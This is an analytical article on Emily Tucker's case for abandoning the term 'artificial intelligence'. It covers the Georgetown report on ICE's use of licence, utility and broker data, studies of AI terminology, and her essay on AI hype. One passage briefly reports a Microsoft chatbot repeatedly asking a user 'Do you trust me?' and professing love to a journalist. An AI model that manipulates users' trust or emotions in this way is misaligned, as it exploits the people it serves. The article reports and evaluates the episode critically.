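# Emily Tucker's case for abandoning the term "artificial intelligence"

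## Tucker's work on deportation and surveillance

Emily Tucker is an American lawyer who directs the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law, a research and advocacy group. In March 2022 she announced in an essay, "Artifice and Intelligence", that the Center would stop using the terms "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "machine learning". Her reason was that these words hide the people and companies who build and use the technology.

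Artificial intelligence (AI) is the usual umbrella term for computer systems that do tasks associated with human thought, such as recognising a face or answering a question. Machine learning is a way of building such systems by fitting software to data instead of writing out its behaviour rule by rule. Two other terms come up often in Tucker's work from before and around the time of the essay. Face recognition is software that compares images of faces to find likely matches, and a data broker is a company that collects personal records from many sources and sells access to them.

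### Career and the Privacy Center

Tucker worked on immigration law before she worked on technology. According to Georgetown Law, she studied at McGill University, earned a master's degree in theology at Harvard Divinity School and a law degree at Boston University, and then spent ten years as a "movement lawyer", helping grassroots groups with organising, lawsuits and legislation. She was policy director at Detention Watch Network, a coalition that opposes immigration detention. At the Center for Popular Democracy, an advocacy group, she worked on state and local campaigns for police reform, for publicly funded lawyers in deportation cases and for "sanctuary" policies, which limit how far a city helps federal immigration agents. She then taught and supervised in Georgetown's Federal Legislation Clinic before moving to the Privacy Center.

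Georgetown Law describes Tucker's writing on police and prison technology as abolitionist, which usually means that the writer wants to end police and prisons rather than reform them. The Center's mission, according to Tech Policy Press' *Emily Tucker*, is to "expose and oppose" government and corporate surveillance. Its staff file public records requests, publish what they find and lobby for laws. In 2022 its money came from Georgetown's law school and from foundations including Ford, Open Society, MacArthur, Kresge and Luminate.

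### What *American Dragnet* counted

Two months after the announcement, the Center published a long investigation of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports immigrants. In *American Dragnet*, Wang, McDonald and colleagues (2022) tried to measure how much of the population ICE could reach through records that other organizations keep. Tucker is the fourth author, after Nina Wang, Allison McDonald and Daniel Bateyko. Harrison Rudolph led the underlying research.

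Their history starts in 2002, when ICE's predecessor set out to deport 314,000 people who had final removal orders. It singled out 5,046 from countries with an al-Qaeda presence, and after about six months had caught 712. Government auditors blamed unreliable address records and recommended buying better ones from commercial sources. ICE, founded in 2003, followed that recommendation on a large scale and also turned to the state agencies that issue driver's licences. In February 2020 ICE agents arrested José Santos Quintero Hernandez at his home in Maryland, where he had lived quietly for years with no police record. The agents told him they had found him because he had recently applied for a licence.

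The investigation took two years. The researchers sent more than 200 records requests to licensing departments, state police and utilities, and received over 9,000 pages. They also went through 108,873 ICE spending transactions from 2008 to 2021, first by hand and then with a machine learning model trained on the surveillance contracts they had already found. They manually checked the transactions it flagged. Ten outside experts, including former government officials, reviewed the text.

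In four figures that made the headlines, Wang and colleagues found that ICE had used face recognition to search the licence photos of 32% of US adults, had access to the licence data of 74%, tracked cars in cities where 70% lived, and could learn the new address of 74% when those adults connected a utility. None of these figures is quite a count of people ICE has looked into. Wang and colleagues explain most of their calculations in the endnotes.

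For the 32%, the researchers had evidence that ICE had requested face recognition searches in 14 states since 2015. They counted all the adult drivers in those states, about 82 million, and divided by the number of US adults. They included every adult driver in a state even if ICE had made only one request there, because the software compares an agent's photo with every photo in the state's database. A driver whose face did not match would never have come to an agent's attention. Six of the 14 states had banned such searches for civil immigration cases by the time of publication.

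The 74% figure for licence data counts adult drivers in 39 states and the District of Columbia whose records ICE can query through Nlets, a non-profit network that connects police databases. This includes drivers in states such as California and Oregon, which let ICE use the network only for purposes other than immigration enforcement. For immigration enforcement, the researchers give 34 states and 146 million drivers, though an endnote gives 35 states and 151 million. Both totals are under 60% of adults. ICE actually searches far fewer records. In Washington State, one of the few places with usable logs, it made 67,822 queries in 2019 and retrieved the records of 33,731 drivers.

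The 70% figure is the weakest of the four. ICE pays for a database of number-plate photos from a company called Vigilant Solutions. According to the main text, the company's commercial cameras cover metropolitan areas with about 54% of the population, while an endnote quotes the American Civil Liberties Union's figure of almost 60%. Police cameras feed the same database and might account for the difference, but Wang and colleagues show no calculation that arrives at 70%. The lower figures are safer to use, though even they count everyone who lives in a place with cameras, including people whose cars were never photographed.

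The researchers also estimate that ICE committed about $2.8 billion to surveillance between 2008 and 2021, with the yearly total rising from about $71 million to $388 million. The estimate covers what ICE promised to spend, since the federal database does not record what it paid out. The researchers say they may have missed some contracts and wrongly included others because ICE describes its purchases so vaguely. The total also includes more than surveillance of the general public. Its largest category, location tracking at $1.3 billion, includes ankle monitors for people whose cases ICE is already handling. ICE committed only about $97 million over the whole period to data brokers, whose records let it reach most of the population.

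A smaller case in the same investigation shows how agents used the records they obtained. When children arrive at the border alone, the federal health department asks them about relatives who could take them in. In 2017 ICE used those answers to find the relatives, and arrested more than 400 people in an operation officially aimed at smugglers. Most of those arrested faced only civil immigration charges. ICE arrested roughly 330 more potential sponsors under a later formal agreement, which the government ended in March 2021.

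### From a utility sign-up to an ICE search

The utility records are the clearest example of information that people give for one purpose being used for another. When a family moves and signs up for electricity, the power company takes their name and new address, and may want to know whether they paid their last supplier. Many companies check this through the National Consumer Telecom & Utilities Exchange, which eight phone carriers proposed in 1993 to warn each other about bad debts and trace customers who had moved away owing money. Gas, water and power companies joined later. The carriers welcomed them because, as they told the Justice Department, utility services are tied to a physical place, so the addresses tend to be right.

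The family's record is now in the exchange's database. Equifax, a credit reporting agency, runs that database and has the exclusive right to sell products made from it. Equifax supplied names and addresses to Thomson Reuters, a data broker, which put them into CLEAR, a search tool for investigators. ICE subscribed to CLEAR from 2010 until February 2021. An agent could use CLEAR to look a person up without getting a warrant or contacting the power company.

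In June 2020, for example, an agent emailed a licensing official in Georgia to say he was at an impasse. He was looking for a tourist who had overstayed a visa. Utility records had shown him that the tourist had recently left an address, and he hoped driver records would show the new one.

Wang and colleagues infer that the records came from the exchange. Thomson Reuters had named Equifax as its supplier in a marketing letter, but no company has confirmed that the exchange was the source. The inference relies on a close match in size: CLEAR advertised over 400 million names and addresses from more than 80 providers, and Equifax advertised over 400 million exchange records from more than 85. It looks sound, since none of the companies denied it when the *Washington Post* published the documents in February 2021. After Senator Ron Wyden pressed the exchange, it told Equifax in October 2021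 to stop selling the data, and Thomson Reuters then told its customers that utility records were no longer available. That would be hard to explain if the exchange had never been the source.

This route had closed seven months before *American Dragnet* came out, so the 74% describes what ICE had previously been able to do. The researchers took that number from state-by-state coverage figures in an Equifax promotional video, combined with census data. By the time the report was published, ICE had switched to LexisNexis, another broker, under a $16.8 million contract. LexisNexis advertised utility records on 210 million consumers without saying where it got them. The researchers could not establish whether ICE's contract included those records.

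Some press coverage dropped this caution. In September 2020, California's governor signed a law against selling utility customers' data. The researchers pointed out that a company could still share the data for free, for example to check someone's credit, and that the recipient could then resell it. They wrote that half of Californians' records "may have still been accessible" to ICE. The Los Angeles Times' *Immigration officials created network that can spy on majority of Americans* (2022) stated without qualification that ICE had found a way around the law. ICE's CLEAR subscription lapsed in February 2021, so its access overlapped with the law only briefly, unless LexisNexis supplied the same records afterwards.

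### State limits and the ways round them

In 2017 Oregon's legislature barred state agencies from giving out addresses and other data for civil immigration enforcement. The ban appeared to work at first. ICE's direct requests to the licensing department for drivers' addresses fell from 40 in 2016 to three in 2018 and none in 2019. In August 2019, with that protection in place, Oregon opened driver's licences to people without immigration papers. In February 2020 the licensing department signed a contract to sell its licence records to Thomson Reuters, and in May it signed another with LexisNexis. Both contracts allowed the data brokers to pass records on to government agencies carrying out their functions, and both brokers sold data to ICE.

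The contracts prove that there was a way around the law, but not that ICE used it. Wang and colleagues have no log of an agent pulling an Oregon driver's record from a broker, and say only that the department "appeared to be allowing" it.

Washington State officials cut off ICE's direct access to one driver database around the start of 2018. Queries from the Department of Homeland Security through a separate police system rose from about 540,000 in 2017 to 997,000 in 2018, but the rise may have had little to do with ICE looking for another way in. Homeland Security is ICE's parent department and also contains the border agency, and in the 2019 figures ICE accounts for only about 5% of the department's queries. ICE did still have another way in, though. In October 2019, licensing staff were telling its agents that they could get photos through the police system.

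ICE did not comment on the findings to the Los Angeles Times. In 2020 court papers, however, it said that the data in commercial products such as CLEAR is often incomplete, incorrect or outdated, which suggests that a listing in a broker's database does not always lead agents to the right address. Since May 2020, ICE policy has also barred its deportation branch from using face recognition solely for civil immigration enforcement. Wang and colleagues respond that ICE's criminal investigators may still use it, and that these investigators' operations regularly end in the arrest of bystanders on immigration grounds.

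Many of their recommendations follow from these gaps. They want states to restrict every kind of disclosure, including free sharing and resale, and to log who searches their databases. They say Congress should require a court order before ICE uses licence data, or forbid the use altogether, and should protect what immigrants tell federal agencies as strictly as it protects census answers. They also want ICE to stop buying bulk records. Their first recommendation, though, is to change the law so that far fewer people are deportable, which they call the "best and ultimately perhaps the only way" to dismantle the system. Someone who thinks most deportations are justified could accept nearly all of the evidence about data and still reject this recommendation.

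### The 2025 foreword and ICE's access since

In May 2025, early in Donald Trump's second term, the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law re-released its investigation, *American Dragnet*, with a foreword. The foreword reinterprets the original findings but, as the Center says there, does not update them. In 2022 the Center had addressed its recommendations to Congress, ICE and the states, but it now calls the hope of being saved by policy change "soothing nonsense".

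Under the new reading, "immigration enforcement" is the wrong name for what the government is doing, because immigration powers come with so few checks that the president can use them against anyone, and because the purpose of the surveillance programmes is to capture nearly everyone's data. The Center also wants to defend privacy as a right to gather and organise, and no longer mainly as an individual's right to be left alone, because one person's data now reveals a good deal about other people.

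The claim about purpose goes further than the 2022 evidence. The history in the 2022 text suggests a more ordinary motive, at least at the start, because officials had lists of people to deport but no addresses, and they could buy records on nearly everyone. A narrower point from the same text holds up better because it does not depend on anyone's intentions. No statute explicitly authorised ICE to collect records in bulk for deportation, and none required the government to use them only for that purpose.

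The Center also writes that it "can be confident" that ICE now reaches a much higher share of people through driver and utility records. It gives no count, and the best-documented utility route closed in 2021. Its examples of new access are more useful, though some are only requests, which don't show that the department got the data. Homeland Security had demanded tax data from the Internal Revenue Service and had tried to get an unemployment database in New Mexico and the records of an elementary school in Tennessee. In April 2025 ICE gave Palantir, a company whose software links separate databases, a $30 million contract to track people's movements with "near real-time visibility". Homeland Security also signed a $2 million contract in 2024 with Paragon, an Israeli maker of phone spyware.

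By mid-2026 agents routinely used some of this on their phones and laptops. The University of Michigan's *Understanding ICE Surveillance* (2026) describes Elite, a Palantir app that gives ICE agents people's addresses and criminal records. It also describes Flock, which sells number-plate cameras, drones and gunshot-detecting microphones. Flock's products allegedly use a person's past movements to predict where they will go next. Flock has partnered with the company Lexipol, whose grant programme pays the upfront costs for police departments that install the cameras. The University of Michigan treats this as an incentive for local police to gather data for immigration enforcement. The police would then be a local source for a federal agency, as Oregon's licensing department was before them.

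## The 2022 argument against the words "artificial intelligence"

Tucker (2022), in *Artifice and Intelligence*, gives the Center's reasons for dropping the three terms in a short essay. It starts with a 1950 paper by the mathematician Alan Turing and ends with a claim about what privacy is for. Her argument has four steps:

1. Turing replaced the question "can machines think?" with the question of whether a person could mistake a computer for a human being, and he hoped people would stop asking the first question.
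2. People now talk as if machines think. They picked up the habit from technology companies, which sold data-heavy software under the name "AI", and not from any real advance towards thinking machines.
3. The name leaves the public ignorant of the technology and deferential towards it.
4. This suits companies and governments that want to watch people without having to explain themselves.

### Turing's two questions

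*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) describes an "imitation game" in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden computer and tries to work out which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average questioner would have at most a 70% chance of guessing right after five minutes. He also predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

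Tucker believes the prediction about speech came true first. She points out that journalists and scholars now routinely write that machines judge, interpret, decide and learn. She doesn't count how often they do this, but few readers would dispute the claim.

Her account of what Turing wanted is less reliable. Tucker correctly reports that he called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but she also writes that he never presented the two questions as versions of each other, which is wrong. Turing introduces the second question as "closely related" to the first and calls it "the new form of the problem" and later a "variant". He adds that "we cannot altogether abandon the original form", because people will disagree about whether the swap is fair.

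He then spends much of the paper answering people who deny that machines could think. One of them, Professor Jefferson, had said that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet from emotions it had felt. Turing imagined a machine defending its word choices in an oral exam on its own sonnet, and doubted that Jefferson would dismiss answers that good. The effort Turing put into these replies suggests that he did not want to close the question.

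Turing predicted how people would talk about whether machines think, but he did not express any hope that they would stop asking. He also thought common usage was a poor guide to the answer, since relying on it would amount to taking a Gallup poll, which he called absurd. Tucker complains that loose talk has settled the question by default, so her view is closer to Turing's than she allows.

Tucker suggests that Turing may have had good reason to avoid asking what makes someone human, given how violently the state persecuted him. A British court convicted him over a relationship with a man in 1952, two years after his paper came out, though the law it applied was older than he was. Her suggestion is possible, but nothing in the paper supports it. Her argument doesn't depend on it, because she uses only Turing's forecast about language.

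### The label before and after AlexNet

Tucker bases her history on the work of Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who co-founded the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. In *The Steep Cost of Capture*, Whittaker (2021) argued that the celebrated advances of the previous decade came mainly from data and computing power that a few large companies controlled, and "were not due to fundamental scientific breakthroughs". She dates the change to 2012 and AlexNet, an image-recognition program that showed how much an established method could gain from more data and computing power. In a passage that Tucker quotes, Whittaker writes that companies then "(re)branded machine learning and other data-dependent approaches as AI". She compares the industry's hold over AI research with the US military's influence on science during the Cold War.

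John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" in a grant proposal he wrote with three colleagues for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College, according to Bender (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence*. Researchers had treated machine learning as a branch of AI for decades before AlexNet. Companies therefore did not invent the name or apply it to methods that scientists had kept separate. They could still have changed how often people heard it and which products it covered, which is the more sensible reading of "(re)branded". Tucker herself mentions the "scientific aspirations originally encompassed by the term".

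There is some evidence that companies stretch the term. Conklin, L'Hôte and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating About the Social Implications of AI*, say that companies call products AI to attract investors even when the products don't use it. They cite press coverage from 2019, including a report that about 40% of Europe's "AI start-ups" did not really use AI.

Tucker's claim that marketing is "in large part" why the public talks of thinking machines is harder to support. She relies on one history, by Whittaker, a critic of the industry. AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* gives the same account of 2012 but cites Whittaker for it, so it adds no separate confirmation. Films, novels and AI researchers had been describing thinking machines since long before 2012.

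Emily Bender, a linguist and prominent critic of the term, argues instead that "artificial intelligence" does not refer to a coherent set of technologies. If she is right, the name was a problem from the start, and what companies did after 2012 matters less. Tucker's argument is compatible with the term having been a respectable scientific one until companies spoiled it.

### Whether the words mislead people

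Tucker writes that the term "artificial intelligence" now serves mainly to "obfuscate, alienate, and glamorize". Her evidence is a 2021 brief that Conklin and colleagues wrote for the FrameWorks Institute, a think tank that studies how to communicate about social issues.

Conklin and colleagues interviewed 25 Americans for about two hours each, asking about AI in policing, child welfare and health care. The interviewees tended to use "AI" for anything new and impressive. They thought of Fitbits, but mostly not of search engines or the software that selects social media posts. They understood that data went in and answers came out, but gave little thought to the algorithm in between or to who had designed it.

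Tucker sorts these misconceptions into two kinds: the public does not know what AI is, and the public assumes AI is smarter than they are. The second fits only part of what the interviewees said. They thought computers were better than people at storing and retrieving information, and so expected computers to make more accurate diagnoses. But they thought people were better at jobs that called for care or creativity. One interviewee found the idea of robots looking after children or the sick as unrealistic as "a dress made of water".

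The brief cannot show that the word causes any of this. According to the methods described in the FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating about the Social Implications of AI* (2021), the interviewers explored what "artificial intelligence" meant to people but did not compare it with any other wording. The same people might have been just as confused about "automated decision software". The institute also says that its sample of 25 people is too small to be statistically representative.

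Tucker's most striking quotation from the brief is about "predictive algorithms", not "AI". It says that people think of these algorithms as divination, a way of seeing the future. The Center still uses "algorithm", which appears in the essay's examples of better wording. Conklin and colleagues recommend explaining what "prediction" means by comparing it to a weather forecast. For "AI", they recommend defining the term and repeating the definition often.

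Experiments that change only the wording are better evidence. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021) reports two. In the first, 397 English speakers, most of them in Britain, each rated one of ten terms without any further description. People who saw "artificial intelligence" thought of something more human-like than people who saw most of the other terms did. They rated it as more capable than an "algorithm", an "automated system" or "machine learning", and as harder for humans to control than a "computer program" or a "robot". The choice of term explained 14% of the variation in how human-like the thing seemed and 18% in how capable it seemed.

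These ratings support Tucker, though less clearly for "machine learning", which she also wants to drop. But the term used made no detectable difference when participants judged whether what they had rated would do better or worse than a human at thirteen tasks, from forecasting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. Langer and colleagues suspect that asking for a direct comparison with humans may have hidden an effect.

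Their second experiment is stronger evidence against Tucker's argument. In it, 622 people read about a decision at work, such as a system rating a call-centre employee from recordings. The description used one of six names for the system, though some participants read about a human manager instead. People trusted "artificial intelligence" less than an "algorithm", a "robot" or a "sophisticated statistical model". They also thought it less fair than the algorithm or the statistical model. The experiment measured trust and fairness with only one question each, and answers to a longer set of questions about fair procedure did not differ between the terms. Still, if the term "artificial intelligence" made people defer to the machine, it should have raised their trust.

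Inie, Druga, Bender and a fourth co-author cite Tucker's essay as part of the motivation for their 2024 study, *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*. They showed 954 people eight pairs of invented products, such as two drone systems or two legal advisers. They described one product in each pair, chosen at random, in human-like language, such as software that "knows" or "decides", and the other in plain language. Participants then chose the product they would trust for themselves, or the one they thought would work better for its users.

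Participants chose the human-like descriptions about 51% of the time on both questions, which is not significantly different from an even split. On personal trust, they initially chose language that presented the software as a thinker 56.5% of the time. That fell to 49.8% when the researchers used the same kind of language for other products, so the products probably mattered more than the verbs.

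Some participants' comments are more awkward for Tucker than the averages. One plain description replaced "powered by artificial intelligence" with "powered by automatic pattern matching". A participant who saw it wrote that they would trust this product with their data "more than any AI". A few others also failed to recognise AI in the plain wording. Only a handful of people made this mistake, but their comments show that dropping the term can hide the technology from someone who would have objected to it.

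The study is a limited test of Tucker's claim. Participants had to choose between two products, and some said they had picked the lesser evil. Several product names, such as AI Scan Guards, contained "AI" however the product was described. Inie and colleagues also measured trust, while Tucker is at least as worried about understanding.

An explanation can improve people's understanding of AI while still using the term. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) covers three survey experiments from 2022 and 2023 with 7,867 US adults in total. In the last experiment, some participants read a short text about the people who choose the data, design the software and interpret the results, while a control group read nothing. Two versions of this text, which both used "AI" throughout, lowered agreement with the idea that AI doesn't need humans, by about 4% and 6%. Only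 one of the two differences was statistically significant at the usual threshold.

Explanations of AI can also mislead. In focus groups and interviews, FrameWorks Institute found that telling people AI is not conscious calmed their fears of it taking over. The institute warns that the same statement might make AI seem objective and free of error, because a machine without feelings sounds impartial. A definition alone was also not enough to show people that AI can be biased. By August 2026 the institute was advising communicators, in *Communicating the Social Implications of AI*, to keep the term "artificial intelligence" but avoid metaphors implying that AI "thinks", "decides" or "knows" on its own.

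These experiments give Tucker some support on "glamorize", since the name makes software seem more human and more capable, but they don't support her claim about deference. None of them ran the fairest test of her claim, which would compare a sentence of the kind the Center now writes, naming the company and describing the method, with the same sentence using "AI".

### Surveillance, privacy and the Baldwin Test

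Tucker says that the public's ignorance is "not an accident". Companies profit from it, and governments get surveillance that is cheap, convenient and easy to buy without a public debate. She offers no document or witness to show that anyone chose the word "AI" to deter questions. She would need only the weaker claim that vague language makes scrutiny harder and that the people who escape scrutiny have little reason to speak more clearly.

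Even so, the term "artificial intelligence" may not matter much to surveillance. The Center's own investigation showed that ICE extended its surveillance mostly through driver records, utility sign-ups and data brokers. These arrangements remained largely unknown to the public without being called AI.

Tucker could have made more of the FrameWorks interviews here. Conklin and colleagues were surprised to hear almost no worries about "Big Brother". Interviewees who imagined software that could spot crime or child abuse in advance mostly welcomed more surveillance. A mistaken idea of what the technology can do seems to have made them less wary of the people using it, which is roughly what Tucker fears. The interviews cannot show, however, that the term "artificial intelligence" gave them that idea.

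Tucker connects her argument to privacy through a philosophical question. To ask whether machines can think, people also have to ask what it means for a human being to think. She calls this a "liberatory question" because people who treat a computer as an authority stop trying to find out what their own minds can do, which makes them easier to sell to and to govern. People need some freedom from being watched and sorted to explore the question "alone and together", and she considers protecting that freedom part of the purpose of privacy. Her view goes well beyond the usual concern with who holds whose data, and someone could accept it while still calling the software AI.

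Tucker contrasts Turing's test with what she calls the Baldwin Test, after the American writer James Baldwin. In his essay *Why I Stopped Hating Shakespeare*, Baldwin recalled resenting English because it reflected none of his experience. He came to suspect that he had only learned to imitate the language and had never used it. The test was whether he could make it express what he had lived through. Tucker argues that writers who use the term "AI" are imitating in the same way, and that giving it up forces them to find words for what they actually know.

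Tucker says that Turing treated the wish to tell the real from the imitation as a distraction, while Baldwin treated it as a "North Star". This is unfair to Turing, because the questioner's only task in his test is to tell the two apart. Baldwin is also an imperfect model for giving up words, since he kept the language he had quarrelled with and made it his own. But Tucker presents the decision to drop the term as a "creative practice" for the Center's own staff, not as a new taboo. It could work as a writing discipline whether or not the term has ever misled the public.

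### Passing as human and proving theorems

In March 2022, Tucker wrote that there was "no indication that we are close" to a computer that people reliably mistake for a human, but one existed three years later. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had participants chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time and then pick the human. Participants picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a human-like persona. They were therefore right only 27% of the time, and Turing had asked for no more than 70%. With the same instructions, Meta's Llama 3.1 was picked 56% of the time. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, was picked 23% of the time.

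Her other premise was that the novelty of AI products came from huge datasets and "turbocharged processing power", not from any scientific discovery. Whittaker's claim was weaker: the advances were "primarily" due to data and computing, with no "fundamental" breakthrough behind them. Tucker's premise was already too strong in 2022, because Google researchers had published the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, in 2017.

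Since then the products have become much more capable. In July 2024, Google DeepMind announced that two of its systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, had solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school-age mathematicians. That score would have earned a human contestant a silver medal, though the systems took up to three days on some problems and contestants get nine hours in all. AlphaProof wrote its solutions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and it solved one problem that only five contestants had solved. Results like this are hard to reconcile with Tucker's statement that computers are not yet capable of "anything similar to" human intelligence, unless solving such problems doesn't count as intelligence. They do not show that a scientific insight went into building the systems, and Whittaker may still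 be right that the systems' abilities come mostly from data and computing power.

Tucker's marketing explanation depends most on the outdated premises. She argued that companies must have taught people to talk of thinking machines, because the machines had given them no reason to. This still holds as history, since people talked that way before machines could pass as human. But it no longer explains why a journalist in 2026 writes that a model "solved" a problem, when the model did produce the solution. The charge that the term glamorises the products is weaker for the same reason, because a name flatters a product only if the product is worse than the name suggests.

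Tucker's charge that the term obscures what it describes holds up better. However well the software works, someone who applies for unemployment benefits and hears that "AI" checked their identity still does not know which company's software compared their face with which photo. Her argument about who benefits does not depend on machines being weak either, since more capable surveillance is worth more to its buyers. She did use the supposed weakness of computers to dismiss the fear that machines themselves could take away human agency, and that dismissal now needs a separate argument. Her question about what it means for human beings to think depends on neither premise, and people have more reason to ask it now that a program can pass for a person.

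## Whose interests AI hype serves, according to Tucker

ChatGPT came out eight months after Tucker gave up the term "artificial intelligence", and by the spring of 2023 newspapers were printing long conversations with chatbots. In *Our Future Inside The Fifth Column*, Tucker (2023) turned from the name to the industry's whole message. Critics call that message AI hype, meaning claims about AI's power, promise or danger that go beyond the evidence and benefit the people selling it. She starts by asking why a technology executive would want software that dupes people into treating it as human, a question she thought reporters had neglected.

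### The hammer and the advertising business

Tucker proposes that companies have three motives: advertising revenue, monopoly control of whole industries, and enough political power to stop governments from restraining them. She calls these "educated guesses", because companies rarely have to tell the public what their products are for, but in the next sentence she calls them "obvious". Her evidence is what executives have said in public and what chatbots wrote in published transcripts; she has no internal documents or insiders to cite.

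Tucker's example for advertising is a person shopping for a hammer. On a search engine, the shopper types a few words, and the company learns that someone wants a hammer. With a chatbot, the shopper may explain that they have just moved to an apartment in a new city, that the move damaged a vintage chair, and that their toolbox went missing. The shopper gets a good recommendation, and the company can use the story to advertise many other things and to predict what similar people will buy. She adds that chatbots are fun, and that people share more and are easier to influence when they are playing.

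This guess has held up well. Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its chatbot to choose the ads and posts they see on Facebook and Instagram. People can opt out only by not using the chatbot, according to Fortune (2025). Emily Bender told the magazine that her next worry was a chatbot that nudges people to disclose more.

OpenAI started showing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, the ads depend on the current conversation, past chats and what ChatGPT has stored about the user. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a language model that infers what a user wants over several turns of conversation, which is very close to the hammer example. More than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns by 21 October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

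OpenAI shows advertisers only total views and clicks, never the conversations. It keeps ads out of chats about health or politics, and according to its *Ads in ChatGPT*, under-18s and users on several paid plans see no ads. Users can turn off personalisation, although the current conversation still helps select the ads. But hiding the conversation from the hammer seller doesn't address Tucker's example, which was about what the chatbot company learns.

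Advertising revenue is still modest for a service of this size. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) gives an annual rate of $1 billion in August, when ChatGPT had over a billion weekly users. That is about a dollar per user per year, though many of them saw no ads. Tucker thought advertising could not explain the scale of the investment, so she turned to the other two motives.

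### From trust to dependence

Tucker's argument about monopoly begins with the wording of chatbot responses. In one published exchange, Microsoft's chatbot repeatedly generated the question "Do you trust me?" Tucker thinks that users who consider the question, whatever their answer, have already started to treat the software as something that could be trusted and stopped thinking about the algorithm and its owner.

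Tucker says that companies are "no doubt" optimising for this, but she can't know that. In another of her examples, the same chatbot told a *New York Times* columnist that it was in love with him, and he kept talking to it on Valentine's Day. She suggests that declarations of love may be a reliable way to hold people's attention. But Microsoft shortened the chatbot's conversations within days of his column, which it would have had little reason to do if it wanted this behaviour.

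Tucker argues that people who are comfortable with chatbots will then accept them in place of a nurse, a teacher or a clerk. Employers will be tempted to make the switch too, since software needs no days off and cannot organise for better conditions. Her main example is health care, where she worries about lost jobs but more about lost knowledge. As algorithms take over administration and chatbots take over patient care, fewer people will know how to do the work. A hospital without such people could not easily leave its supplier, which could raise prices or change the software without telling anyone.

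This dependence gives companies political power. Tucker asks how a legislator would stand up to OpenAI if it owned the software that managed care in most of the country's hospitals. She doesn't think splitting the market among more companies would solve the problem, because hospitals would still depend on the same kind of company.

The first step in this chain may be unnecessary. Tucker writes that nobody will have to persuade doctors and nurses, since the sale can happen "between billionaires". If so, it hardly matters whether patients find the chatbot lovable. In her one example of dependence that already existed in 2023, 27 states used a private company's face scans to check people claiming unemployment benefits. The claimants went along with it because they needed the money, not because the technology charmed them. The example makes her fear of dependence more plausible, but it also makes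 the human-like manner of chatbots less important to her argument.

Tucker gave no date or measure for her prediction of dependence, so it is hard to test. She expected one company to control schools, another transit and another the media. In late 2026 the leading companies were still competing with each other and offering similar products, which does not closely match her prediction.

Her prediction that legislators would be slow has held up better, at least in the United States. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote in December that there were "no new laws" eleven weeks after the head of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had called for oversight. The labs had signed only a voluntary accord at the White House. But Tucker expected companies to use their power to resist restraint, and several were now publicly asking for it.

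### Whether AI is a surveillance technology

Tucker links her fear about political power to data collection. She writes that companies can build these products only by amassing billions of pieces of data about billions of people. Once schools, hospitals and employers rely on the products, people cannot get through the day without being surveilled, and a movement against surveillance has little chance.

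Meredith Whittaker made a similar point at a 2023 conference, saying that "AI is a surveillance technology". In October, Castro responded with *No, AI Is Not a Surveillance Technology*. He wrote it for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which has published work on what it calls the "tech panic cycle".

Daniel Castro first objects to how surveillance technology is defined. The American Civil Liberties Union's definition is so broad that it includes printers and email systems, which the group then has to list as things lawmakers should leave alone. Castro would classify a technology by its primary purpose. Binoculars can be used to spy, but most owners use them to watch sports or birds. He says AI's purpose is to do tasks that usually need human intelligence, such as finding tumours in scans, improving crop yields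 or writing computer code.

Castro's farming example is a good answer to Tucker's claim that such products always require mass data about people, since a crop forecast can run on weather records. It is a weaker answer to Whittaker, who had also called AI "a way to entrench and expand the surveillance business model", which is a claim about how companies make money. Castro replied that generating code has nothing to do with collecting personal data, but three years later, a chatbot that writes people's code also picks ads based on their conversations.

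Castro suggests that privacy activists lost the arguments over face recognition and police cameras, and now call these things AI to get a second chance at banning them. This doesn't fit Tucker, who had stopped using the term a year and a half earlier. He also says that attacking AI is the only way these groups can stay relevant, but he has no more evidence for this than Tucker has for her guesses about executives.

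### Warnings of danger as sales talk

Tucker's most contested claim is that companies warn about dangerous superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, in order to sell their products. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told ABC in 2023 that people should be happy his company was "a little bit scared" of its work. Tucker compares him to a maker of toxic chemicals who wants praise for knowing they are toxic. She says nobody who really feared their product would talk like this, and calls it "sales rhetoric" for rich buyers who want something that powerful. She argues that it also distracts the public from the takeover she does fear, by the companies themselves.

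She reads a well-known open letter in the same way. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. Tucker points out that the institute had received millions from Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, and that the letter told everyone else to stop at the point OpenAI had reached. (Tech Policy Press later corrected her essay's account of Musk's support.)

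The letter addressed all AI labs, including OpenAI. Musk had left OpenAI's board in 2018 and founded a rival, xAI, in the same month the letter appeared. He may well have had a commercial interest in a pause, but it would have been in slowing OpenAI down, so the letter is poor evidence that OpenAI was advertising its own product.

Many people who warn about AI have nothing to sell, and some of them now make the same complaint as Tucker. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion by selling shares to the public the next day, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. Constantin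 (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reported that the Center for AI Safety also accused the company of presenting self-improving AI to investors as an advantage and of lobbying to weaken safety bills.

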